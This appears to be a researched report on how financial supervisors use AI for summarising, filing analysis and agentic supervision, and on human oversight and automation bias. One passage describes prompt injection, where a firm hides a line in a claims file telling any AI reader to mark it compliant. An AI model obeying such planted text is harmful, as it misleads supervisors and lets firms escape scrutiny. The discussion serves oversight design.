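The scores are now out of date, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and current models are far better at reading long documents. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that Amazon cautioned at the time that other models might perform differently, and that ASIC expected later ones to improve. Defra, the UK's environment department, reports in *Green summarisation* that its earlier trials of large language models produced high-quality summaries, and it is now asking whether smaller models can do the job with less energy.

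Some later government trials relied on users' opinions. In the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025), staff found Microsoft's assistant useful for finding and summarising information but unsuitable for more complex tasks. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency found that users across the government perceived gains in summarising and writing first drafts. These opinions help show whether a tool saves effort, but they are weak evidence about omissions because a user who has not read the source cannot report what the summary left out.

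A trial by US Federal Reserve staff has better numbers. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) had three professional analysts answer 30 questions about each of several large European banks, using thousands of pages of public disclosures. The questions ranged from whether a bank had a certain policy to its exact exposure to an industry. The analysts answered about half the questions by hand. For the rest, they used a search tool built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and had to accept its first answer without opening the documents. At least two weeks later, they returned to those questions and could ask the tool for more or consult the documents.

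Analysts working by hand took an average of 4.0 minutes per question, and 52.9% of their 153 answers agreed with those of an earlier research team that had spent longer and used several levels of review. Of the tool's 168 first answers, 58.9% agreed. With so few answers, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is still much better for AI than ASIC's. Accuracy improved most when the analysts could follow up, although they were also seeing the questions for the second time.

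The score for unaided staff matters as much as the score for the tool. Busy supervisors who read thousands of pages also miss things, and even ASIC's staff lost almost a fifth of the marks. A fair test therefore compares a summary with what staff would find in the time they have.

However, each question in the Federal Reserve trial named the fact to look for, while ASIC's model had to select what to include in its summary. Supervisors can also ask about specific facts, but they have to know which questions to ask. For example, asking "Did any director vote against a proposal or ask for a delay?" would probably have brought out Ms Okafor's objection, which the instruction "summarise the minutes" did not.

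The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the country's central bank, is testing a chatbot that searches nearly 20,000 of its analytical documents, according to Capital Brief's *RBA's Michele Bullock reveals in-house AI chatbot 'RBAPubChat'*. The chatbot is a research tool, since another body supervises Australia's banks, but supervisors build assistants in much the same way. Zang, in *RBA PubCHAT (Conversational Hub for Analysis and Thought)*, explains that software divides the documents into about 200,000 paragraphs. It then splits the user's question into several narrower ones and finds and ranks matching paragraphs. A language model writes an answer from the highest-ranked paragraphs.

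In a system like this, much of the relevant material can be left out before the model writes anything. On the RBA's hardware, the model can handle about 12,000 words at a time, including its answer, so most of what the search finds never reaches it. The ranking also scores documents lower as they age. This suits questions about current payment habits, but it could hide the most relevant paper on a banking crisis of the early 1990s. A supervisor's assistant with the same setting could miss an old warning about a bank. In September 2025, the RBA was testing the chatbot with a small number of users and planned to evaluate its accuracy later.

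### Analysing every filing automatically

Most of these tools run only on a supervisor's request. XBRL International's *AI on autopilot* describes the case Björn Fastabend made in October 2026 for having AI analyse every filing on arrival. Fastabend runs the BaFin unit that processes filings in XBRL, a format that gives each reported figure a machine-readable label. Under his proposal, supervisors would start the day with comparisons between firms and a list of outliers. Machine learning would find statistically unusual figures, and a language model would explain why they matter.

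The case for analysing every filing automatically is strong. An authority that receives thousands of filings cannot read them all closely, so without automatic analysis, many would realistically go unread. Automatic analysis would also treat every firm alike, including those whose supervisors are overworked or dislike new software. Fastabend sees a benefit in reluctant supervisors getting the results anyway. But supervisors would lose the choice they usually have about whether to use a generative tool, and they may never see a filing without an analysis attached.

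Fastabend accepts that the system would sometimes report problems that do not exist, and suggests that a second AI could check the facts. It could compare each finding with the filing and reject those without support, but it would not catch a problem the first model had overlooked unless it also read the whole filing.

Fastabend also wants a fully traceable record behind any finding that leads to regulatory action, because a bank told to hold more capital will ask where the figures came from, and "the system identified a concern" does not answer that question. This requirement does not cover filings in which the AI found nothing, since there is no finding to trace. A year earlier, writing in a personal capacity in *Steps to a New Reality*, Fastabend (2025) argued more broadly that authorities should document every step of an AI analysis and always leave the final decision to a person. Under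 that rule, if a bank later failed, an auditor could also see what the software had examined.

Even a good record can lead to the wrong figure. XBRL International (2026) describes an experiment in which Fastabend asked a language model the same question about American company filings five times and got five different answers. The model had not made up any numbers, but the official list of labels contained 80 concepts related to revenue, and it chose differently each time. A reviewer could have traced each answer to a filing and still not known whether it was the right figure. Fastabend's remedy was to give the model specialist knowledge about which concept to use.

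### Tracing a statement to its source, and what it costs

Passage-level citation links each statement to the paragraph that supports it, which is much more useful than a link to the whole document. In the board minutes, a link from "approved an increase" to the sentence about the vote would show the supervisor the words "six votes to one", and the supervisor would then ask who had voted against. Citation can reveal an omission if the missing fact is close to one that the summary includes. If the minutes had recorded the vote without the count, and the objection ten pages earlier, the link would not have revealed the objection.

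APS Academy's *Lunch and Learn* describes an RBA tool for searching internal policies that returns a generated answer, the three most relevant paragraphs and links to the documents. Readers can compare the answer with the paragraphs, but they have to work out which paragraph supports which statement. The RBA encourages staff to treat the tool as one resource among several.

One authority in Prenio's survey is developing a chatbot that cites its sources. A citation lets a reader check whether a passage supports a statement, but it does not explain why the software selected that passage over others. Prenio therefore overstates the benefit in writing that this chatbot eliminates the "black-box" problem of other chatbots.

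The Federal Reserve trial gives some idea of how long checking takes. Botti and colleagues report an average of 0.3 minutes for the tool's first answer, which must be a mistake, because the analysts recorded anything under a minute as half a minute. The averages for the individual analysts imply about 0.6 minutes. With follow-up questions and a look at the documents where an analyst thought it necessary, the average was 1.2 minutes. The earlier team's full set of 4,350 questions would therefore take about 44 hours with the first answers alone and 87 hours with the checks included, compared with 290 hours by hand. Checking would roughly double the time spent with the tool, but the tool would still save 203 hours.

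The analyst who knew most about banking saved the least time. That analyst's average fell from 1.9 minutes by hand to 1.2 minutes with the tool and checks, while another analyst's average fell from 5.5 minutes to 1.0. An authority that relies on its experts, who are most likely to notice an error, to do the checking may therefore save less time than it would expect from the averages.

A spot check takes less time because the reviewer examines only some of the statements. Suppose a draft inspection report contains 40 statements, two of them wrong, and each takes a minute to check. A reviewer who picks 10 at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one error, and one who picks 20 has a 76% chance. To be sure of finding both errors, the reviewer must check all 40 statements, which takes 40 minutes. Ten minutes of checking may be enough for a note of an internal meeting. Internal Auditor,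 a professional magazine, advised in August 2026 that the amount of checking should depend on the stakes, and by that standard a document that could lead to a sanction needs a full check.

Authorities' policies tend to require a check without saying how long it should take. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *AI Transparency Statement* requires staff to review AI summaries of public submissions before relying on them, and calls for records that make the work traceable. APRA, which supervises Australia's banks, requires staff to complete training before they can use Copilot, its preferred tool. A reviewer with ten summaries to check in one afternoon could comply with a review requirement just by reading each summary and finding that it made sense.

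To measure what a summary leaves out, somebody has to read the complete source before seeing the summary, write down the important points and then compare the two. Checking the statements in the summary can't do this. An authority can do the full comparison for a sample. At Italy's CONSOB, each green bond disclosure now takes ten minutes to analyse with AI. Giving one in 20 a full four-hour analysis would add an average of 12 minutes per disclosure. It would also help some of the staff keep the ability to analyse a disclosure without the tool.

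## How much of the work can be handed to the system

A draft letter has no effect until somebody sends it, but an authority could let an agent send it too. Authorities that promise human oversight may mean different things by it. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) compare three arrangements. A human in the loop approves every output. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. A human in command sets limits in advance, and the system acts within them.

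### One request for information

Suppose an FCA agent that monitors complaints finds that complaints about refused claims at one insurer have doubled in three months. The obvious next step is to ask the insurer for some of its claims files.

If a person has to approve each output, the agent drafts a request and a supervisor reads it before it is sent. For example, the agent may draft a letter requesting 400 files. If the supervisor thinks 40 would be enough, they change the number and send the letter. If the supervisor is on holiday, the letter isn't sent until they return.

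Under monitoring, the agent sends the request for 400 files and adds it to a list that the supervisor can check. The supervisor can withdraw the request, but by then the insurer knows that the FCA is interested in refused claims. The power to intervene is much more useful if the agent holds each request for a day before sending it. This differs from approval because the request still goes out if the supervisor does nothing.

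When limits are set in advance, nobody at the FCA checks the letters that fall within them. Senior officials have decided that the agent may ask any insurer for up to 50 closed claims files, at most once a quarter, and must give it ten working days to reply. Any larger request goes to a person. These limits prevent the request for 400 files, but they cover only the problems that the officials thought of. If enforcement staff are quietly investigating the same insurer, a letter within the limits could still alert it to the investigation. A supervisor who knew about the investigation would have held the letter back.

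### Five roles for the human

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes in some detail how a regulator could divide this kind of work between AI agents and staff. The FCA's Board had asked Sheldon Mills, who was then close to leaving the regulator, to study how AI could transform retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Most of the review, published in July 2026, concerns firms and their customers, but its sixth priority recommendation proposes an "agentic supervisory model" for the FCA itself.

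The review describes five roles a person can have, using a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. The last column below applies the roles to the insurer.

| Human role | Who does what | Suggested work for the FCA's agents | The request to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person does the task, with AI as a tool | Searching, summarising, drafting, checking | The supervisor asks for earlier letters to the insurer |
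| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | The same | They write the request together |
| Consultant | The AI leads and the person gives guidance | Monitoring risk indicators, linking evidence across firms, proposing further enquiries | The agent plans the inquiry and asks which concern matters most |
| Approver | The AI prepares actions and the person authorises key steps | Preparing supervisory actions, information requests and findings about groups of firms | The agent writes the request and the supervisor approves it |
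| Observer | The AI acts within limits and the person monitors the results | None | The agent sends the request |

The name "consultant" is confusing because the review describes the role in two ways. In the executive summary, the AI compares options and makes recommendations while the human decides, so the AI sounds like the consultant. In the diagram, the AI leads and consults the human. The work suggested for the FCA fits the diagram, since agents would run the workflow and ask supervisors for a judgement when one was needed.

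Mills advises the FCA to develop AI to the consultant and approver levels and to stop before observer. Supervisors would then remain responsible for key decisions. In all four permitted roles, a person should agree before the insurer hears anything. The roles, from operator to approver, differ in how much the agent has done by the time the person gets involved.

That change matters more than the scale suggests. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises levels of autonomy for picturing a single loop with humans either inside or outside it. The loop comes from John Boyd, an American military strategist who divided decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd put almost all of the complexity in orienting, which means working out what kind of situation this is, but levels of autonomy concentrate on who decides and who acts. At the approver level, the supervisor decides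 whether to write to the insurer, but the agent has already worked out which complaints belong together and what might explain them. A supervisor who accepts that account has few reasons left to refuse the letter.

The stopping point is also not entirely firm. An approver authorises "key steps", so somebody must decide which steps are key. Agents at this level would monitor firms continuously and bring outliers to supervisors, who would not see the cases the agents judged to be normal. The review also recommends automating routine, lower-risk processes, which are already at the observer level if nobody approves the results.

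The largest exception is for exchanges between agents. At present, a firm interprets its obligations, assembles evidence, files a return and answers follow-up questions, while supervisors read what it sends. Under the proposed model, an FCA agent could put its questions to an agent at the firm. Mills would keep human supervisors responsible for engagement with firms "outside agent-to-agent communication". In the insurance case, the FCA's agent might ask for refused claims by month, find a rise in refusals on travel policies and ask what reasons staff had recorded. The two agents could get through 20 questions in a minute, while the same exchange by letter might take months. Each question is a request to a firm for information, but the supervisor might approve none of them.

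The review leaves open how widely the FCA should allow this, though it suggests the FCA might have to proceed case by case. It calls for protocols, agent identities, permissions, audits and rules on when to bring in a person. Large firms could probably join sooner than small ones, which may need simpler interfaces.

A supervisor who reads quarterly returns never learns of most small breaches, while an agent continuously monitoring a live data feed could report all of them. Mills therefore wants the FCA to reconsider how serious a problem must be before it responds, so that better monitoring does not discourage firms from taking reasonable risks.

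### What the FCA has committed to

The review recommends that the FCA "consider" these steps and leaves the decisions to the FCA's Board and executives. The advice to stop at approver becomes policy only if they adopt it.

The FCA's commitments for 2026/27 are more modest. According to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*, its work programme includes a tool to speed up the authorisation of firms and generative AI to review documents and support supervision. The FCA also promises to keep human decision-making at the core of regulatory actions, which would be compatible with any of the first four roles.

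The FCA's leaders have been more ambitious in speeches. Two weeks before the review was due, its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the regulator was exploring agentic AI as its "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets (Rathi, 2026). The AI would process a billion rows of data a day, alongside supervisory judgement, to tackle market abuse faster. "Exploring" is a weaker claim than Resch's earlier statement that the FCA already uses agentic AI for this purpose, so the work may still have been experimental.

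Rathi also did not explain what the first responder would be allowed to do. If the agent gathered background on every alert and passed all the alerts to analysts, people would still choose the cases. If it closed the alerts it classified as harmless, it would be making the final decision on most alerts, and analysts would see only the rest.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, spoke at a Bloomberg event in October 2026, and the FCA published her speech as *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, the FCA plans to become an "agentic regulator", automating more of its supervisory work, analysing what firms do and intervening more quickly when it identifies potential problems. Faster intervention could mean that staff get earlier warnings, or that AI agents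 contact firms themselves.

Three days later, Rathi described a smaller role for agents in a draft speech for London's annual City Dinner. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* reports that agents could review cases, bring together firms' returns and intelligence, and flag gaps or worrying details for staff. Human specialists would still judge possible AI-driven manipulation and risks to the wider financial system. The draft gave no timetable. This casework help is roughly at the operator or consultant level, although an agent that flags gaps in a file also influences which ones a busy supervisor notices.

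### Why approving everything may not scale

If an authority does become agentic, the simplest safeguard would be for a person to approve everything its agents produce. The argument that this cannot work runs as follows:

1. Agents increase the number of outputs that need approval.
2. The time staff have for approving them grows much more slowly, if at all.
3. Each output therefore gets less attention, until reviewers can no longer judge what they approve.
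4. Approval then becomes a formality, and the authority needs another form of oversight.

Suppose a team of supervisors has 600 minutes a day for approving agents' letters. With 40 letters, each gets 15 minutes, enough to open the file and notice that 400 claims are too many. With 400 letters, each gets 90 seconds, and with 4,000, each gets nine seconds. The records would look the same in all three cases, with a supervisor's name beside every letter.

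The number of letters also understates the work, because an agent may do a great deal before it produces one. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, held a consultation on sound practices for AI in June 2026. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB warned in its draft that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. If an agent takes 200 steps, each with an independent 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Many mistakes would be harmless, but a supervisor who reads only the letter cannot tell which ones the agent made.

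Agents are also taking on longer tasks. Mills cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models can complete in about half of attempts, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models. Supervisory work differs from programming, but a person who approves the product of a 27-hour task has much more to check than one who approves a paragraph.

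The FCA's workload is likely to grow. EconoTimes reports that, under a planned reform, the FCA would begin to supervise about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company service businesses for money laundering, in phases from late 2028. On the day of the City Dinner, Lyon (2026) reported in *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns* Rathi's view that the unchecked rise of AI had sharply increased the risks to the financial system.

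A regulator has some control over how much its staff must approve. If an AI agent drafted 4,000 letters, the FCA could send only the 40 that its staff can read properly, whereas a bank must accept or refuse every card payment its customers attempt. Some real problems would then go without a letter, as they do now when supervisors run out of time.

Alerts are harder to limit than the actions a regulator chooses to take. Even if software flagged only one in a million of the FCA's billion daily rows, it would produce 1,000 alerts a day, which would take analysts 250 hours to review at 15 minutes each. Staff can therefore keep up with approving actions more easily than with reviewing alerts.

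An authority also has some choice over how much staff time goes to checking. An agent that assembles a file in minutes saves an analyst hours, and some of those hours could go to checking. However, the authority probably bought the agent to cover more firms, so managers will be tempted to use all the saved time for extra cases. Hiring AI specialists does little to provide more time for checking. EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* reports that hundreds of people applied for two senior AI jobs at the FCA, but people in such jobs are unlikely to do much routine checking, such as reading letters to insurers.

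Whether rushed approval becomes a formality depends partly on human behaviour, which experiments on reviewers have tested, and partly on the output being approved. Nine seconds may be enough to review a request to resend a missing page, while 15 minutes may be too little to review a request for a trading desk's private messages.

### What could replace approval

The FSB's June draft lists six forms of oversight. Besides the three already described, it includes AI-in-the-loop, in which software monitors the system and alerts people when its performance falls or its behaviour drifts. A kill switch lets people stop the system, and contestability lets those affected challenge a result. In the draft, the FSB favours a human in command for agents because reviewing decisions one by one does not scale. As agents multiply, it expects other AI systems to do more of the monitoring, while institutions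 and individuals remain accountable. The final report came out in October and, like the draft, contains 12 practices. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) covered its release.

Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had taken a similar position in May. They questioned the human in the loop as a governance tool and suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. But accountability mostly works after the event. Knowing which executive will answer for a mistaken letter does not stop the agent from sending it, unless that executive has found another way to prevent mistakes.

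The forms of oversight that could replace approval also need a signal that draws a person's attention to the right case. Shankar S, a governance adviser who promotes their own standard, points out in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB, that this signal often comes from the system itself. In one of the FSB's examples, a person steps in when the AI reports low confidence in its output. A wrong output reported with high confidence would not trigger a review. If the FCA's agent had high confidence that a bad winter had caused the insurer's complaints to double, it would move on without alerting a supervisor.

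Shankar S proposes asking whether the trigger for intervention, the information the person receives and the means of stopping the system are each independent of the system. The test is useful even to someone who doesn't accept the rest of the proposed standard. A monthly count of complaints from a separate database would pass, but a confidence score would not. A second AI would only partly pass, because two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. According to The Asian Banker, some securities regulators are already experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which their international body, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge".

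One of the FSB's case studies suggests a way to keep the number of human approvals manageable. A large bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, far too many for people to review. Its agent proposes detection rules, and the fraud team approves every new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. According to the draft, the system contributed to that fall, but comparing two periods cannot show how much was due to the agent or to human approval of its rules.

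The fraud team approves each rule but not each blocked payment. A regulator sending a questionnaire to 200 insurers could likewise approve the questions and the method of choosing firms instead of reading 200 identical letters. This works because the letters are alike. But a supervisor who approved only a rule for choosing people to interview about insider trading would not have considered whether any of them had an innocent explanation for what they did.

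### From banks to a body with coercive powers

The FSB (2026) wrote its practices for the boards and senior managers of financial institutions, and the Bank of England remarks also concerned the governance of firms. Regulators face the same limit on how much their staff can read, but the reasons for accepting looser oversight apply less well to them.

A bank that wrongly blocks a payment can release it and compensate the customer, who can also move to another bank, but an insurer in the UK cannot choose a different conduct regulator. The FCA can also require information by formal notice, and a court can punish a firm that refuses without good reason. An official who uses such a power should be able to explain why this firm had to hand over these documents. Saying that the request was within the agent's limits explains only why the agent was able to send it. A general set of limits also may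 not satisfy the legal tests of whether a human took a decision.

A regulator's agent also reads documents from people who may want to mislead it. The FSB draft warns of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI will read. An insurer under investigation could put a line in a claims file telling any AI reader to treat the file as compliant. The supervisor would receive a clean summary and might approve it. Firms could also send such instructions through their own agents if those agents can talk to the regulator's. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* adds that an agent's links to databases and other agents can turn one failure into a much wider problem. The FSB recommends giving agents only the access they need, so an agent that reads a firm's documents should not also have permission to close a case against that firm.

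The FSB's draft recommends closer oversight for agents that handle money, especially customers' money. It calls for human approval, or for two people to authorise a transaction above a certain value, as well as restricted access to payment systems and a record of every transaction. A regulator needs a comparable threshold, but the value of a transaction is a poor measure of how burdensome a compelled interview is.

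### Matching autonomy to the act

The best reply to the scaling argument is that a regulator can set different levels of oversight for different tasks. Mills expects firms to automate more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and to use stronger controls where an action seriously affects a customer. The review also says that the FCA's own use of AI should meet the standards it expects of firms. For a regulator, this means asking how much an act intrudes on a firm or person, and whether the regulator could undo the harm if the act was a mistake.

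Volume is much less of a problem for severe measures such as fines. An authority may sort thousands of documents in a day, but it imposes few fines, and each follows months or years of work, so people can decide every one.

The last column of this table is a suggestion, not FCA policy.

| Act | Burden on the firm or person | Can the authority undo a mistake? | How far to let an agent go |
|---|---|---|---|
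| Sort incoming documents | None at first | Yes, if somebody notices | Act within set limits, with staff checking samples |
| Close an alert | None on the suspect, but possible victims lose protection | Yes, if somebody looks again | Close only narrow, tested types, with staff checking samples |
| Ask a firm to correct a missing figure | A few minutes' work | Mostly | Act within set limits, including a cap on requests per firm |
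| Ask a firm for new information | Hours or days of work, and the firm learns of the regulator's interest | Only in part | Draft the request for a supervisor to approve |
| Compel documents or an interview | Legal compulsion, lawyers and anxiety | Only in part | Assemble material for an official who decides |
| Restrict a firm's business | Possible loss of customers within days | Rarely in full | Assemble material for senior officials who decide |
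| Impose a fine | Money and reputation | It can repay the money, but not restore the reputation | Search and check the file, while a committee hears the accused and decides |

Under this approach, the FCA's agent could ask the insurer to supply a missing total without approval, but a supervisor would have to approve the request for claims files. Exchanges between agents would need the same division. Twenty questions about the format of a return might be harmless, but the question about why staff refused claims should go to a supervisor first.

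How intrusive a task is does not reliably show whether to automate it, because failing to act can also do harm. Closing an alert places no burden on the suspect, but if the suspect was cheating customers, closing it harms them, and they cannot complain about an alert they never knew existed. Small burdens can also add up. If five FCA agents each send a small firm two minor requests a week, the firm has ten to answer, even though each agent has kept within its own limits. The cap on requests therefore has to apply to the firm's total from all the agents.

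A minor act can also affect a severe one much later. Suppose an agent sorting the background material in the takeover case had filed Wednesday's newspaper rumour under "irrelevant". This would have harmed no one at the time, and anyone could have reversed it. But two years later, the file used by the committee considering a fine would lack the article that might explain why the man bought the shares. A person should therefore search the original material, including the documents the agent set aside, for an innocent explanation before a case moves from an alert to a formal investigation, and again before a penalty.

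## Automation bias and how people use algorithmic advice

A human check before a formal investigation protects the man in the takeover case only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. Researchers have studied this willingness for decades, at first in settings such as aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert panel's review of research, describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

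Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output. For example, the analyst reviewing the man's purchase might open an inquiry because the score is high, despite having read Wednesday's newspaper rumour about the takeover. Automation bias can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. The same analyst might notice in the broker's records that another client bought the shares minutes after a call from the law firm, but let it pass because the software had not flagged that client.

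In both cases the analyst had enough information to see that the software was wrong. If the analyst had never received the second client's records, the miss would have been a fault in the system, and a more sceptical analyst would have missed the trade too.

Relying on a tool is often justified, even though it produces some errors. Suppose a tool sorts 90% of alerts correctly and an analyst working alone sorts 80% correctly. If the analyst cannot tell which alerts the tool gets wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time and accept being wrong in 10% of cases. An authority therefore cannot detect automation bias from how often its staff agree with a tool. Agreement in 95% of cases could mean that the staff have stopped using their own judgement or that the tool is very good. To find out which, the authority would have to look at the cases where evidence in the file contradicted the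 tool's output.

People can also misuse advice without overtrusting machines. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. A supervisor who thinks small brokers are careless might accept every alert about a small broker but look for an innocent explanation when an alert concerns a large bank. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A policy brief from the German research institute ZEW (2023) cites evidence that American judges could have jailed considerably fewer people without reducing public safety if they had followed an algorithm's recommendations.

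### Why people follow advice they could see is wrong

Rejecting algorithmic advice usually takes more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer mistakes. Supervisory software could easily create the same problem, for example by letting an analyst accept a recommendation with one click but asking for a written reason to reject it. Earlier research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that complex tasks and time pressure may also increase reliance on a machine.

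When software rarely makes mistakes, checking its work seems pointless. A reviewer who finds one mistake in 100 summaries has spent most of that time confirming what the software wrote. Most alerts, by contrast, are false, so analysts see mistakes all day and may be more likely to dismiss a true alert than to believe a false one. But they rarely see a mistake among the cases the software did not flag. In the earlier example with the stricter threshold, only about one unflagged trade in 25,000 was abusive, so an analyst would learn to ignore unflagged trades.

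The consequences for the reviewer also matter. If an analyst closes the alert and the man turns out to be an insider trader, the records will show that the software flagged him and the analyst let him go. If the analyst opens an inquiry and he turns out to be innocent, the analyst can point to the software's recommendation. Suppose the analyst thinks letting a guilty man go would be 50 times as bad for their career as investigating an innocent one. Opening an inquiry is safer for the analyst whenever the chance that the alert is right exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the newspaper rumour cuts that chance from 10% to 3%, the analyst will still open the inquiry.

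This analyst understands the evidence and is responding to the incentives, so training on automation bias would probably not change the decision. The analyst might decide differently if a manager treated needless inquiries as mistakes.

### Experiments with officials and professionals

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction of how well each teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

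In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

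The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because it had no comparable group of civil servants tested before the scandal.

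The finding on automation bias is also narrow. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so people who deferred too much to both would not appear biased. If an analyst ignores the newspaper in favour of an AI alert, it makes little difference to the man in the takeover case whether the analyst would have done the same with a colleague's memo.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals respond to discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. One group decided alone. Another received advice from a "generic" AI that considered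 gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode it in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

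This does not necessarily mean that the participants trusted the machine too much, since some may have preferred the money to a fair decision. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and in the researchers' tests the generic banking model was 91.7% accurate, against 84.5% for the fair one. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Supervisors might similarly put their authority's targets first if nobody has told them when to depart from a recommendation.

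Evidence from officials doing their ordinary jobs is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a manager's approval. They had heard the caller's account, which probably helped.

Whether an experiment finds automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn money by finishing many small tasks quickly, and gave them unfamiliar problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks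 that matched their work. Three others with experts and realistic tasks did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Experiments on the public therefore probably overstate automation bias among professionals, although professionals still show it.

### When a person improves on the machine

Automation bias is only one reason a human reviewer might fail to improve a decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23).

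The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
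| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. In the fake-review task, participants could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they also could not tell when the AI was wrong, and they lost four percentage points of accuracy by overriding it.

The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose between fixed options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Deciding whether to open or close an alert is a choice between fixed options, while drafting an inspection report is closer to a creative task.

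The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them used much weaker AI than authorities have now. As models improve, more tasks will probably move into the group where the AI alone does better. There are still reasons besides accuracy to have a person decide. A fine, for example, needs an official who can hear the accused and answer for the result. But an authority that keeps a person in the process to catch errors should check that its staff are good enough at the task to recognise them.

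*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent field evidence on this question in finance. It studied loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the study compared the profit from the officers' terms with the estimated profit from the AI's terms.

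The officers improved the result in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The middle half of the results spanned more than six percentage points, so an officer's decision could raise or lower profit substantially. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. The company had brought in loan officers partly because the AI was refusing too many applicants, so these officers were quite willing to override it. The study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any money the officers saved by refusing loans the AI had recommended.

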